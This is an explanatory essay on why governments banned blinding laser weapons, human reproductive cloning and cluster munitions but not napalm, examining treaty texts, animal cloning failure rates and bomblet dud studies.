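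That spring, Norinco offered the ZM-87 for sale at an arms fair in the Philippines. The company's leaflet advertised the weapon's power to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Meanwhile, the US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a laser fitted to an M-16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and disable enemy sights and sensors, but the Army also said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck thinks these two weapons helped the campaign because many ministries stopped believing that the problem lay in the distant future.

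In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser programmes, several of which the public had not known about. Two members of Congress, Patrick Leahy and Lane Evans, had already been pressing the Pentagon. In July 51 members signed a letter to the defence secretary, William Perry. Pentagon officials argued over the policy all summer. On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 weapons and 25 training versions. The next day Perry announced that the United States would prohibit lasers "specifically designed" to blind the unaided eye permanently, and would support a treaty against them.

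The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. China had not said what it thought of a laser ban, but it was willing to negotiate. The chairman of the laser committee allowed just four half-day sessions, because mines were the main business. The committee finished its text on 5 October and the conference adopted it on 13 October, but the talks on mines collapsed.

### What the four articles say

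The ban in Article 1 takes the words "specifically designed" from Perry's statement, which delegates understood differently. France took them to mean that blinding had to be a weapon's only purpose, while the American delegation said it could be one purpose among several. The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on ambiguous wording and asked for the American reading to be written out. The United Nations text therefore covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a manufacturer cannot escape the ban by adding a second use.

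The article protects only "unenhanced vision", so it does not protect a soldier looking through binoculars or a gunsight. Austria proposed the ban on transfers, and that ban was still in doubt two days before the committee finished.

Article 2 requires precautions with other military lasers, including training for soldiers. Many governments had wanted a simpler rule against blinding as a method of warfare, but Britain and the United States feared that it would expose soldiers to war crimes charges if a rangefinder accidentally hurt someone. Germany replied that their soldiers were more likely to be victims of lasers than to be prosecuted for using them. The compromise placed the duty on states, and the protocol does not explicitly prohibit soldiers from deliberately blinding an enemy. France, Mexico, Ecuador and Iran said at the time that they wanted such a rule or thought the protocol already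 contained one.

Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use. In informal talks on 3 October, negotiators added the phrase "including laser systems used against optical equipment". The phrase makes sense for a camera or an electronic sight, where the beam destroys a sensor and doesn't reach anyone's eye. But binoculars intensify the beam and pass it to the eye, blinding the person holding them while leaving the binoculars intact. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call this incidental, so the exemption can't apply. That is probably the better reading, but the European Parliament called the provision a loophole, and an army that wanted to blind enemy spotters could find some support in the text.

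Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible loss of sight that is "seriously disabling", and sets the threshold at less than 20/200 on the Snellen scale, which is used for opticians' charts. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. The scale is poorly suited to laser injuries. John Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, explained that it measures blur and that health officials use it largely for cataracts. A laser destroys patches of the retina, and the scale does not measure the resulting holes in the field of view. Delegates kept the figure because they wanted a way to establish a violation. According to Doswald-Beck, one delegation added that its weapons designers needed it. The test uses both eyes together, so a soldier who lost all sight in one eye would not count as blind.

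The protocol does not prohibit research, production or stockpiling. Ten countries wanted a ban on production, but four objected that it would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. India supported an article under which parties would consult each other about compliance, but the committee ran out of time for that as well. Members do not have to declare what they hold, and the protocol provides for no inspections or penalties.

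### Did the missing remedy bring about the ban?

Evidence that blinding had no remedy was available well before most governments acted. The experts had examined protection by mid-1990, and the ICRC sent their findings to every state in a book published in 1993. If the lack of a remedy had been enough to put lasers on the agenda, attention should have risen then. The best evidence that it mattered is that attention did rise in the months after the ICRC's brochure, which explained why no protection was possible. But the brochure also described the misery of sudden blindness, and the ICRC was lobbying ministries at the same time.

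The lack of protection or treatment can't be the only reason blinding lasers were banned. Soldiers have no reliable protection against artillery shells either, and surgeons can't regrow a leg, yet shells are legal.

One reason may be that armies did not much want them. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke or dust weakens it, and the person firing often can't tell whether it has hit anything. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on these weapons without fully fielding one. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, Goldblat's study for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, reached a similar view, as did Human Rights Watch after interviewing people in the American programmes. Lodal's statement is probably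 better evidence than Human Rights Watch's findings, because Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, while he was explaining a decision by a government that had opposed one.

The low military value of blinding lasers explains the protocol's terms well. The United States kept every kind of laser it relied on, including rangefinders, target designators and weapons against sensors, and gave up a kind for which its officers had found little use. Low value explains the timing less well, because blinding lasers had been no more useful in January 1995, when the American delegation still opposed a ban.

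Horror at blinding is another possible explanation. Peters points out that governments banned exploding bullets and poison gas simply because they found them inhumane, without any objective test of suffering. The ICRC put gas victims on its cover, which suggests that it expected the same reaction to blinding lasers. Some officers shared this horror, including Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the American force covering the UN withdrawal from Somalia in early 1995 and refused to let his troops use experimental lasers to dazzle people. But horror had not led governments to act in 1986. Doswald-Beck also remembers officials who readily agreed that civilians needed protection and could not see why there should be limits on what happened to soldiers in combat.

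The fear that the weapons would spread fits the timing best. The LCMS was small enough for one soldier to carry, and the ICRC warned that terrorists and criminals would want lasers like it. There were Japanese reports in 1995 that Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, had planned to attack a police building with a vehicle-mounted laser. The manufacturer of the ZM-87 was ready to export it. When the Pentagon announced on 12 October that it had cancelled the LCMS, its spokesman said the country had a chance "to stop a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon".

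Fear that blinding lasers would spread doesn't fully explain the ban either. A treaty can't bind groups such as cults, and one written mainly to stop proliferation would have banned production, which this one did not.

The lack of protection probably mattered most in combination with this fear. An army with a technological lead can usually tolerate some copying if it can defend its own troops. The United States led in laser weapons, but it also had more soldiers using binoculars, sights and aircraft than any likely enemy. Without effective goggles, it stood to lose more from the spread of blinding lasers than it could gain from having the best ones. The Marine Corps had reached the first half of this argument but concluded that it needed its own laser, whereas Perry's office chose to stop. The lack of treatment also mattered because it made the wound permanent, which was a large part of the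 horror.

Blinding lasers reached the agenda indirectly. Sweden and the ICRC had kept raising the issue for years, the outcry over landmines led to a conference, and two weapons close to sale made the threat seem real. Most of this account comes from people who took part. Doswald-Beck worked for the ICRC, and Peters attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, so both may overstate the campaign's influence.

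### The record since 1995

The United States went further than the protocol required. Perry's original statement seemed worded to allow the LCMS, which was officially meant to target optics, but the Army cancelled the weapon anyway. In November 1995 an Army lawyer argued that the protocol forbade only mass blinding and left soldiers free to blind an individual enemy. Perry rejected this in a letter to Evans the following May. He acknowledged that the treaty did not cover research or production, but wrote that the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using". By 1996 there were also signs that Norinco had taken the ZM-87 off the market.

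Protocol IV permits dazzlers because they are not designed to blind permanently. American troops in Iraq used green ones from 2006 to warn drivers approaching checkpoints, and injured the eyes of some fellow soldiers. The eye is most sensitive to green light, so a weaker beam can dazzle. Some later models also measure the distance to the target and cut the power if a person is too close. These changes partly provide the fix that experts doubted in 1995, but they still protect people's eyes only if the device works and nobody looks at it through binoculars.

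The accusations since then have mostly concerned lasers of this kind. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a green laser, and China said the equipment was harmless and measured speed and distance. Neither incident is a clear breach, since both took place outside an armed conflict and neither government claimed that anyone was permanently blinded. The closest case to an alleged use of a banned weapon came in 2003, when press reports said that North Korea, which has never joined the CCW, had probably aimed a ZM-87 at two American helicopters.

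It is hard to say how much of this restraint is due to the treaty. The treaty doesn't forbid stockpiling and nobody inspects arsenals, so a country could legally keep a secret stockpile. An army that never wanted the weapon would also behave the same way as one that was obeying the ban. The best evidence that the treaty had some effect is the LCMS, because the United States had just paid for it.

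The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, and the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes* lists 111 parties. The Ottawa Convention has about 50 more, but the protocol's parties include China, Russia and the United States (which joined in 2009). The UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* shows that Iran, Syria and Myanmar are among the countries outside the CCW altogether. It also lists 90 countries that have accepted a 2001 amendment extending the CCW to civil wars, which delegates in Vienna had meant Protocol IV to cover from the start.

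The 1995 conference left production, stockpiling and compliance for later review conferences to consider. The seventh met in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), procedural disputes prevented it from reviewing how members were carrying out existing rules.

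## Why did countries ban human reproductive cloning before anyone had done it?

Governments began banning human reproductive cloning before anyone had cloned a human, and there is still no credible report that anyone has. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced the child or a DNA test. Lawmakers had evidence only from animals, and the experiment that suggested human cloning was possible also provided some of the first evidence that it was dangerous.

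### How cloning works and how often it fails

A cell in a sheep's udder has the same genes as the sheep's other cells, but chemical marks on its DNA help keep the genes it doesn't need switched off. When a scientist moves that cell's nucleus into an emptied egg, a step called nuclear transfer, the egg has to clear away the marks and return the genes to the state they have in a new embryo. This process, called reprogramming, often goes wrong because a body cell's DNA hasn't been prepared the way the DNA in eggs and sperm has.

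In *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (1997), Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues describe how they made Dolly. They fused 277 eggs with udder cells from a six-year-old ewe and grew them inside other sheep for six days. They recovered 247, of which 29 had developed far enough to use, and put those 29 embryos into 13 ewes. One ewe became pregnant and gave birth to Dolly in July 1996.

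Most of the 277 eggs failed within a week, before anyone had put them in a womb, so the figure does not mean that 276 lambs died, as people sometimes imply. The losses during pregnancy are more worrying for anyone thinking of trying this with a woman. The team cloned sheep from adult, fetal and embryonic cells, and early scans showed 21 fetuses in total. Only eight lambs were born alive, a loss of 62%, compared with about 6% after natural mating. One of the eight died within minutes. Four fetuses were already dead at about day 110 of a roughly 147-day pregnancy, and two of those had abnormal livers.

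By 2002 scientists had cloned sheep, mice, pigs, goats and cattle. *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002), a report by an expert panel of the American National Academies, found that in all five species few attempts succeeded, many clones died late in pregnancy, and the newborns were often abnormal or soon died. The pregnancy could also be dangerous for the mother. Egg donors would face risks too, because the hormones used to collect eggs can overstimulate the ovaries. If each donor gave ten eggs, repeating the Dolly experiment in humans would take 28 donors.

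Researchers later traced some of the failures to faults in a process called imprinting. People inherit two copies of most genes, but for some genes only the mother's or only the father's copy should be active, and a chemical mark shows which. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that cloned monkey embryos had lost several of these marks. The marks were still missing in the placentas at full term. Those placentas were on average more than one and a half times as thick as normal, and some contained unusual calcium deposits. Almost half the cloned embryos had developed normally in the dish for the first week, but most of the pregnancies that followed failed at around day 40.

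### The case for going ahead

At its August 2001 workshop, the panel heard from three people whose organisations had announced plans to clone humans. Their arguments, as the National Academies summarised them, had some merit. They said that animals might be a poor guide to human cloning, since at least one gene that is imprinted in mice is not imprinted in people, and that ordinary human reproduction often fails too. They also argued that fertility clinics had better methods for growing embryos than animal laboratories did, and could test each embryo and abort any fetus with a defect.

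The panel replied that humans have many other imprinted genes, possibly as many as 100. When ordinary pregnancies fail, they mostly fail early, often before the woman knows she is pregnant, while clones tend to die late in pregnancy or after birth. Better growing conditions would prevent only some of the defects. Screening would miss many of the rest because nobody had developed the right tests. Ultrasound can't detect the small faults in lung tissue that had killed newborn animals.

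The would-be cloners also argued that adults should be free to accept the risks. The panel answered that an infertile man who wants a clone risks little except his money, while the child, who bears the greatest risk, can't consent. Derek Parfit's non-identity problem complicates this answer. A child born with damaged lungs after cloning would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say that cloning made that child worse off. But cloning still endangers the woman who carries the child, and most people think it is wrong to create a child who will suffer badly if one can avoid it.

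The panel thought no responsible doctor was likely to try. It still wanted a law with heavy penalties, because private fertility clinics had much of the necessary equipment and some groups had said they would go ahead.

### Unsafe for now, or wrong for good?

The public learned about Dolly on 23 February 1997. Within days President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel he had recently appointed, 90 days to advise him. The commissioners disagreed about much of the ethics. So did the religious thinkers they consulted, some of whom thought cloning could be justified in certain circumstances. But the commissioners agreed that cloning a child would be a "premature experiment" with unacceptable risks, and that nobody should attempt it for the time being. They wrote that "time is an ally" because animal research would continue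 and the country could go on debating the other objections.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission therefore proposed a moratorium, and called it critical that the ban expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Clinton proposed a bill with a five-year limit. According to a note in the files of his Domestic Policy Council, the reason was that public opinion had already changed about artificial insemination, heart transplants and test-tube babies. Alexander Capron, a law professor on the commission, told The Spokesman-Review that he didn't know what position its members would take in three to five years.

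Opponents of cloning saw the time limit as a trick. Hope Shand of the campaign group RAFI, now the ETC Group, said that "a five year ban is no ban at all". Scientists would need at least five years, she said, to make cloning safe enough for any woman to risk it, so the law would expire just as it began to matter.

The National Academies panel avoided this problem by setting a condition as well as a date, a choice that also faces anyone who proposes a moratorium on AI. It wanted a review of the science within five years, but it said that governments should reconsider the ban only if the review found cloning likely to be safe and effective, and if a broad national debate suggested that a change was warranted. To show that cloning was safe, researchers would have to:

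- reduce abnormalities in cloned animals, including monkeys, to the level seen in babies born through existing fertility treatment, or show that humans are less prone to the defects;
- find ways to show that a cloned human embryo had been reprogrammed normally;
- find ways to monitor embryos and fetuses for the defects that cloning causes.

The panel considered only the science and medicine and left the ethics to others. Even so, under its proposal, evidence of safety alone would not have ended the ban.

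Other bodies objected to cloning itself. In November 1997 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a declaration that reproductive cloning is "contrary to human dignity" and that countries should not permit it. The World Health Organization called it ethically unacceptable the following year. A 1998 protocol from the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, forbids "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another", whether living or dead, and makes no exception for safe methods.

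In July 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush had set up, unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Its members called the practice "not only unsafe but morally unacceptable", according to Baptist Press. The council also argued that the experiments needed to make human cloning safe would be unethical, since the early ones would be carried out on children. On that view, human cloning would remain unsafe permanently unless animal research alone could settle the question.

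"Dignity" is a vague word, and the declarations don't define it. The usual argument concerns the child's position in the family. A man who raised his own clone as a son would also be the child's much older twin, and the man's parents would be the child's genetic parents. People would know how the man had turned out and might expect the same of the child. The New Atlantis' *Recommendations*, from a later report by opponents of all human cloning, argues that the practice would turn procreation into manufacturing and encourage people to treat children as products made to order.

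The usual objection is that identical twins share their genes and nobody thinks they have less dignity. The National Academies panel also pointed out that clones would differ from the original because they would develop in a different womb and grow up in a different environment. These points answer the fear of exact copies fairly well, but they are a weaker reply to the worry about expectations. No one creates a twin in order to repeat a particular person, and a father could pressure his clone even if the two turned out quite different.

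### Which argument decided the law?

Some countries legislated before there was any evidence from Dolly, so data on failed sheep pregnancies can't explain their laws. *Variations and voids* (2004), a survey of cloning rules in 30 countries, describes older laws in Spain, Germany, Austria and Britain that already covered some kinds of cloning. The Spanish law made it a crime to create identical human beings by cloning or any similar procedure.

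Cloning reached the agenda in 1997 because it had finally worked once with an adult cell, not because of its failure rate. Scientists had been transferring nuclei from embryonic and fetal cells for more than 40 years without prompting much public concern. The Clinton commission wrote that people were reacting to the prospect of a "delayed" genetic twin of someone who already existed.

A country that cared only about safety would probably pass a temporary ban. *Variations and voids* names three countries that passed one: Israel, New Zealand and Russia. Israel's 1999 law was to last five years. None of the 30 countries surveyed allowed reproductive cloning, though some had no law on the subject. Most of the laws had no end date, which suggests that most legislators wanted more than a delay. But *Variations and voids* warns that a country's rules usually reveal little about the ethical thinking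 behind them. Some bans may be permanent only because nobody expected to want the technology later.

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 banned one kind of cloning, in which a scientist replaces the nucleus of an embryo, and required a licence to create or use embryos in the laboratory. It defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but the method used to clone Dolly the sheep doesn't involve fertilisation. In November 2001 the ProLife Alliance, which opposed research on cloned embryos, persuaded the High Court that embryos made this way fell outside the Act. The ruling briefly left Britain with no law against putting one in a woman's womb. At the time, an Italian fertility doctor, Severino Antinori, was telling reporters he would soon clone babies for infertile couples.

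Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act less than three weeks after the ruling. The Act made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". It had no end date or provision for review. Britain already had a regulator that could have refused licences until cloning was safe, as it could with other fertility treatments, so safety alone did not require a new crime. The Act was aimed at preventing the birth of a cloned child, not at defending the embryo's dignity, since it did not ban research cloning.

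Ministers had been saying for years that reproductive cloning was unacceptable, but they acted when a court ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos, so the timing had little to do with either argument. The emergency Act took days to draft, and it is weak evidence of what Parliament would have done if cloning had been safe. The highest court later decided that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos after all.

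Britain also gave up almost nothing by banning reproductive cloning. No clinic was selling it, few patients wanted it, and British scientists were mainly interested in research cloning, which the Act allowed. For most politicians, the safety and moral arguments both supported a ban, so they never had to choose between them.

The number of countries with bans depends on what counts as a ban. In 2004 UNESCO knew of 21 countries that explicitly prohibited reproductive cloning and eight more that interpreted older laws as prohibiting it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated page from an American group that supports a ban, puts the total at about 46, less than a quarter of the world's countries. The figure is probably higher now, but there is no recent official count. Some countries also rely on medical guidelines or ratified treaties, so the number of laws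 understates how many countries would stop an attempt.

### Why there is no treaty

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN to negotiate a convention against reproductive cloning. Agreement should have been easy to reach, since almost every government opposed the practice.

Countries disagreed about whether to ban research cloning too, since it begins in the same way as reproductive cloning. After several days, a researcher takes the embryo apart for its stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue, instead of putting it in a womb. France and Germany wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and discuss research cloning later. The Vatican, an observer at the UN, was the first to propose banning both, because the Catholic Church regards embryos as human beings. The United States and Costa Rica led the countries that adopted this position.

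Supporters of the wider ban also argued on practical grounds that once laboratories were making cloned embryos legally, someone might divert one to a clinic. The National Academies panel thought a criminal ban on implanting the embryos would address this concern. That is a reasonable answer for people who object only to cloned babies, but it does not address the objection of those who believe the research kills a human being each time.

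More than two dozen countries, including Britain and Belgium, took the other side. They hoped stem cells from cloned embryos would lead to treatments for diseases such as Parkinson's. Some of them also had an industry to protect. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative journalism group, reported in 2004 that British biotechnology employed 19,000 people and that Singapore had opened a research complex with room for 2,000 scientists. A British diplomat denied economic interests affected his country's position. Britain told the General Assembly it would never join a convention banning research cloning.

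In November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone work on a human cloning treaty for two years. A group of mainly Islamic countries had proposed the delay, and most of them had not yet settled their policy. The full Assembly later cut the delay to one year, which changed little. A Danish diplomat told the Center that time favored his side, because after five more years there would be significant research to defend. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly, blamed the Americans for wasting a chance to make reproductive cloning illegal everywhere.

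He had a point, since few of the countries able to clone anyone would have joined the wider treaty that the United States wanted, and many of that treaty's supporters had no cloning laws at home. But the countries that wanted a narrower treaty had also refused to compromise. Each side preferred no treaty to the other side's, and the countries that cared most about reproductive cloning could ban it themselves.

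In March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted the non-binding *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005), which calls on countries to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Opponents of research cloning could read this as a condemnation of it, while supporters could reply that research cloning was compatible with dignity and so was not covered. The vote was 84 in favour and 34 against, with 37 abstentions. UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008) attributes many of the votes against and the abstentions to the linking of reproductive and research cloning, so they are not evidence of support for cloning babies. The working group recommended another attempt at a binding ban, limited to reproductive cloning, but no convention followed.

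The same disagreement stopped Congress from passing a ban. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* describes an early bill from Senator Dianne Feinstein that would have imposed a $1 million fine for implanting a cloned embryo, protected research cloning and expired after ten years. The bill never reached a vote. In 2003 the House passed a ban on all human cloning, but it stalled in the Senate. Bush's council had divided similarly the year before, when ten members wanted a four-year moratorium on research cloning, seven wanted to permit it under regulation and one abstained.

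The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person, although several states do. The Food and Drug Administration has claimed since 1998 that nobody may try without its permission, because it regards a cloned embryo as a biological product or a drug. Critics doubt that a court would agree, because pregnancy is not a disease and the embryo is not a treatment for one. Nobody has cloned a person in the United States in nearly three decades despite the lack of a federal ban, so the bans elsewhere may not be what prevented it there. The failure rate and the disapproval of other doctors may have been enough to deter people.

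### What the monkeys changed

For some years it seemed that primates might be impossible to clone. Scientific American reported on a study of 716 monkey embryos made by nuclear transfer, which found that the embryos lacked proteins needed to divide their chromosomes properly. The researchers concluded that the methods then in use would not work in primates, including humans.

In January 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two cloned long-tailed macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. The researchers had treated the eggs with two substances that aid reprogramming. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) reports that they put 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers, which led to six pregnancies and two live births. They had less success with adult cells, which anyone hoping to copy a living person would need. According to GeekWire, the team transferred 260 embryos in all, which leaves 181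 from adult cells. Two of those led to live births, and both infants died within hours.

The following year the same institute cloned a monkey in which it had disabled a gene. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* reports that 325 embryos placed in 65 surrogates led to 16 pregnancies and the birth of five clones.

Rhesus macaques, the monkeys that medical researchers use most, were harder to clone. Liao and colleagues transferred 484 cloned embryos into 96 surrogates and got one live birth, an infant that died within a day. Because the worst defects seemed to be in the placenta, they tried giving the clone a different placenta. An early embryo has an outer layer that forms most of the placenta and an inner clump of cells that becomes the animal. They took the inner clump from a cloned embryo and put it inside the outer layer of an embryo made with sperm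 and egg. They made 113 cloned embryos and transferred 11 reconstructed ones into seven surrogates. Two became pregnant. One lost twins on day 106, and the other gave birth to a healthy male, who was more than two years old when the team published its results in January 2024.

| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Live births | Survived the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 1996 | 29 | 1 | 1 |
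| Long-tailed macaques, fetal cells, 2018 | 79 | 2 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaques, adult cells, 2018 | 181 | 2 | 0 |
| Gene-edited macaques, 2019 | 325 | 5 | 5 |
| Rhesus macaques, usual method, 2024 | 484 | 1 | 0 |
| Rhesus macaque, replaced placenta, 2024 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

None of the monkey experiments that used the usual method produced as many births per embryo as the Dolly experiment. The comparison slightly favours Dolly, because Wilmut's team transferred only embryos that had survived for six days. Still, two decades of work had made primate cloning possible without making it much more reliable. The placenta method looks like a partial fix, but the evidence for it is a single birth. Using it in people would also mean taking apart an ordinary fertilised embryo for every attempt, which many opponents of research cloning would reject.

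Mu-ming Poo, one of the scientists behind the 2018 result, told the Guardian that there was "now no barrier for cloning primate species" (reprinted by BioEdge). He added that his team had no intention of cloning people and that society would not permit it. The team wanted identical monkeys for studying disease. If the safety obstacle ever shrinks, it will probably be through animal research like this, which the bans on human cloning don't cover.

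The results fall far short of the National Academies' conditions, which would require cloned monkeys to be about as healthy as babies born through fertility treatment. Most cloned monkey fetuses still die in the womb. No country is known to have legalised reproductive cloning by 2026, but because the medical objection still applies, we can't tell whether the moral objections alone would keep the bans in place.

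The reviews that did take place are more informative. Australia banned both kinds of cloning in 2002 and had an independent committee review the law three years later. In 2006 its parliament allowed research cloning under licence but kept a penalty of 15 years in prison for implanting a cloned embryo. California passed a five-year ban on reproductive cloning in 1997 and made it permanent in 2002, before it expired. Russia let its ban lapse in 2007 and had no law specifically against cloning a person for almost three years. In 2010 it restored the ban until a law on the use of cloning takes effect. Shand had feared that temporary bans would end as soon as cloning became practical, but California extended its ban and Russia restored its own while cloning was still dangerous.

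A legislature that objects to a technique mainly because it is unproven can ban it but let ministers permit it later, as Britain has since done with a treatment for mitochondrial disease. In 2008 Parliament replaced the 2001 Act with a wider rule about which embryos a clinic may implant, and gave ministers the power to make an exception for embryos treated to prevent this group of disorders, which pass from mother to child. The treatment moves the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo, so it shares a step with cloning, but the child still has a genetic mother and father. Ministers used the power in 2015, after several scientific reviews of the risks, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births. Parliament gave ministers no such power over cloning, so it would have to pass a new Act before a British clinic could use even a perfectly safe method.

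## Does the lack of a technical fix explain which technologies get banned?

Landmines, blinding lasers and human cloning were all banned, so we can't tell from them alone what caused the bans. Napalm has no technical fix either, but armies can still legally use it against soldiers. To find out whether the lack of a fix matters, we have to compare the three bans with cases like napalm, and with technologies that governments banned even though a fix was available. We also have to treat reaching the agenda and being banned as separate outcomes, because governments can discuss a weapon for years and leave it legal.

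### Testing the fix for cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters small explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and remain on the ground like landmines. The proposed fix was the M85 bomblet. After two armies had fired it in war, a team went to count how many had failed.

Israel Military Industries designed the M85 to fail less often than earlier American bomblets. An artillery shell carries 49 of them and should open 400 to 600 metres above the ground. Each bomblet arms itself as it spins and falls, and should explode on impact. If it doesn't, a slow-burning fuse should set it off soon afterwards.

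The manufacturer claimed that fewer than one in 100 M85s would fail. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%, which implied about 760 duds among the 102,802 M85s their artillery fired, mostly around Basra. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there under British command, remembered two to four duds for every shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total.

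Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon in 2006, which made a proper count of duds possible. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined six strike sites in detail. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and campaigned for a ban. They found failure rates of 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% at the three sites with enough evidence for a firm figure. At another site, at least 20 duds lay in an area 50 metres by 50 metres. If only 1% had failed, Israel would have had to land about 40 shells there.

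The 10% rate may not have been typical. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was leading talks on a ban. The sites also came from deminers' reports of unexploded bomblets, so a strike that left none could not have been included. But this selection probably can't account for the gap. If each of a shell's 49 bomblets has an independent 1% chance of failing, the shell leaves no duds about 61% of the time. Counting only shells that left duds would raise the measured failure rate to about 2.6%, still far below 10%. King and colleagues also left out shells that hadn't opened properly, which would have lowered the measured rate, as would the mostly hard ground, which helps bomblets explode.

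The damage to the duds helps explain why the backup had not prevented more of them. Many had crushed fuzes, or damage from a collision or a nearby explosion, that had stopped them from arming. In an unarmed bomblet, neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct fuze can work. Two parts that each fail 5% of the time should both fail only 0.25% of the time if the failures are unrelated. But if 8% of bomblets suffer damage that disables both parts, at least 8% will be duds, however good the backup is. The battery in a self-destructing mine is a better backup in this respect, because it runs flat whether or not the timer has worked.

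Tests missed much of this. Testers usually fired onto hard ground, where the impact fuze worked well and the self-destruct fuze was rarely needed. King and colleagues concluded that if a treaty set a maximum failure rate, nobody could accurately check whether a weapon met it.

### What the cluster munitions treaty allows

Governments were discussing cluster munitions before this evidence existed. UN mine-clearance officials in southern Lebanon estimated that Israel had fired about four million bomblets of all types, most of them older American ones, and that a quarter had failed to explode. Campaigners tried to work through the CCW in 2006 and left after one failed attempt, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*. Norway opened separate talks in February 2007. The M85 study came out late that year, so it can't have prompted the talks.

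The study mattered in the argument over what to ban. Britain had proposed forbidding only bomblets without a self-destruct mechanism, and other governments wanted to set a maximum failure rate. Human Rights Watch (2025) recalls that when governments sought exemptions, it challenged them to prove that their weapons were accurate and reliable enough. Simon Conway, a campaigner against cluster munitions, similarly told Canadian parliamentarians that the weapons always worked on "pristine testing areas" but failed in huge numbers after combat (testimony published by openparliament.ca). During the final talks in Dublin in May 2008, the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, agreed to give up the M85. The study was probably one reason, but campaigners and other governments that wanted a treaty were also pressing him.

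The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted on 30 May 2008, sets no maximum failure rate. It does exempt a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and attack a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each can also deactivate itself electronically.

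M85 submunitions are packed 49 to a shell, weigh about 300 grams each and can't detect targets. Germany's SMArt 155, an anti-tank shell with two submunitions that search for vehicles, is allowed. If 10% of submunitions fail, an M85 shell leaves about five duds on average, while a shell with two submunitions leaves one dud for every five shells fired. Governments therefore did accept a technical fix for cluster munitions, but it combines small numbers and better aim with the self-destruction that manufacturers had first offered.

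A perfect self-destruct fuse would not have prevented most of the recent harm from cluster munitions. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that they killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 946 in attacks and 117 through unexploded remnants. Ukraine accounted for 927 of the total.

Some governments and manufacturers continued to trust the M85. Israel stayed out of the treaty and began replacing older bomblets with the M85, Ynetnews reported. Norwegian People's Aid has since reissued the study, and its *Notice of Re-Release* still denies that any manufacturer can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. It adds that even a 1% rate would have left about 40,000 duds in Lebanon. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counts 111 parties to the treaty after Lithuania became the first to leave, in March 2025. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

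### No fix and no full ban

Napalm is a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it lands on as it burns. No redesign could prevent the burns without making the weapon useless. In 1972, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Phan Thi Kim Phuc, a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl, running naked from a napalm attack.

Governments discussed incendiary weapons for much of that decade, and adopted Protocol III of the CCW in 1980 to restrict their use. Armies may not aim these weapons at civilians or drop them from aircraft on a military target inside a concentration of civilians, but they may still use them against enemy soldiers. The protocol also does not cover munitions that set fires only as a side effect, such as white phosphorus shells made to produce smoke.

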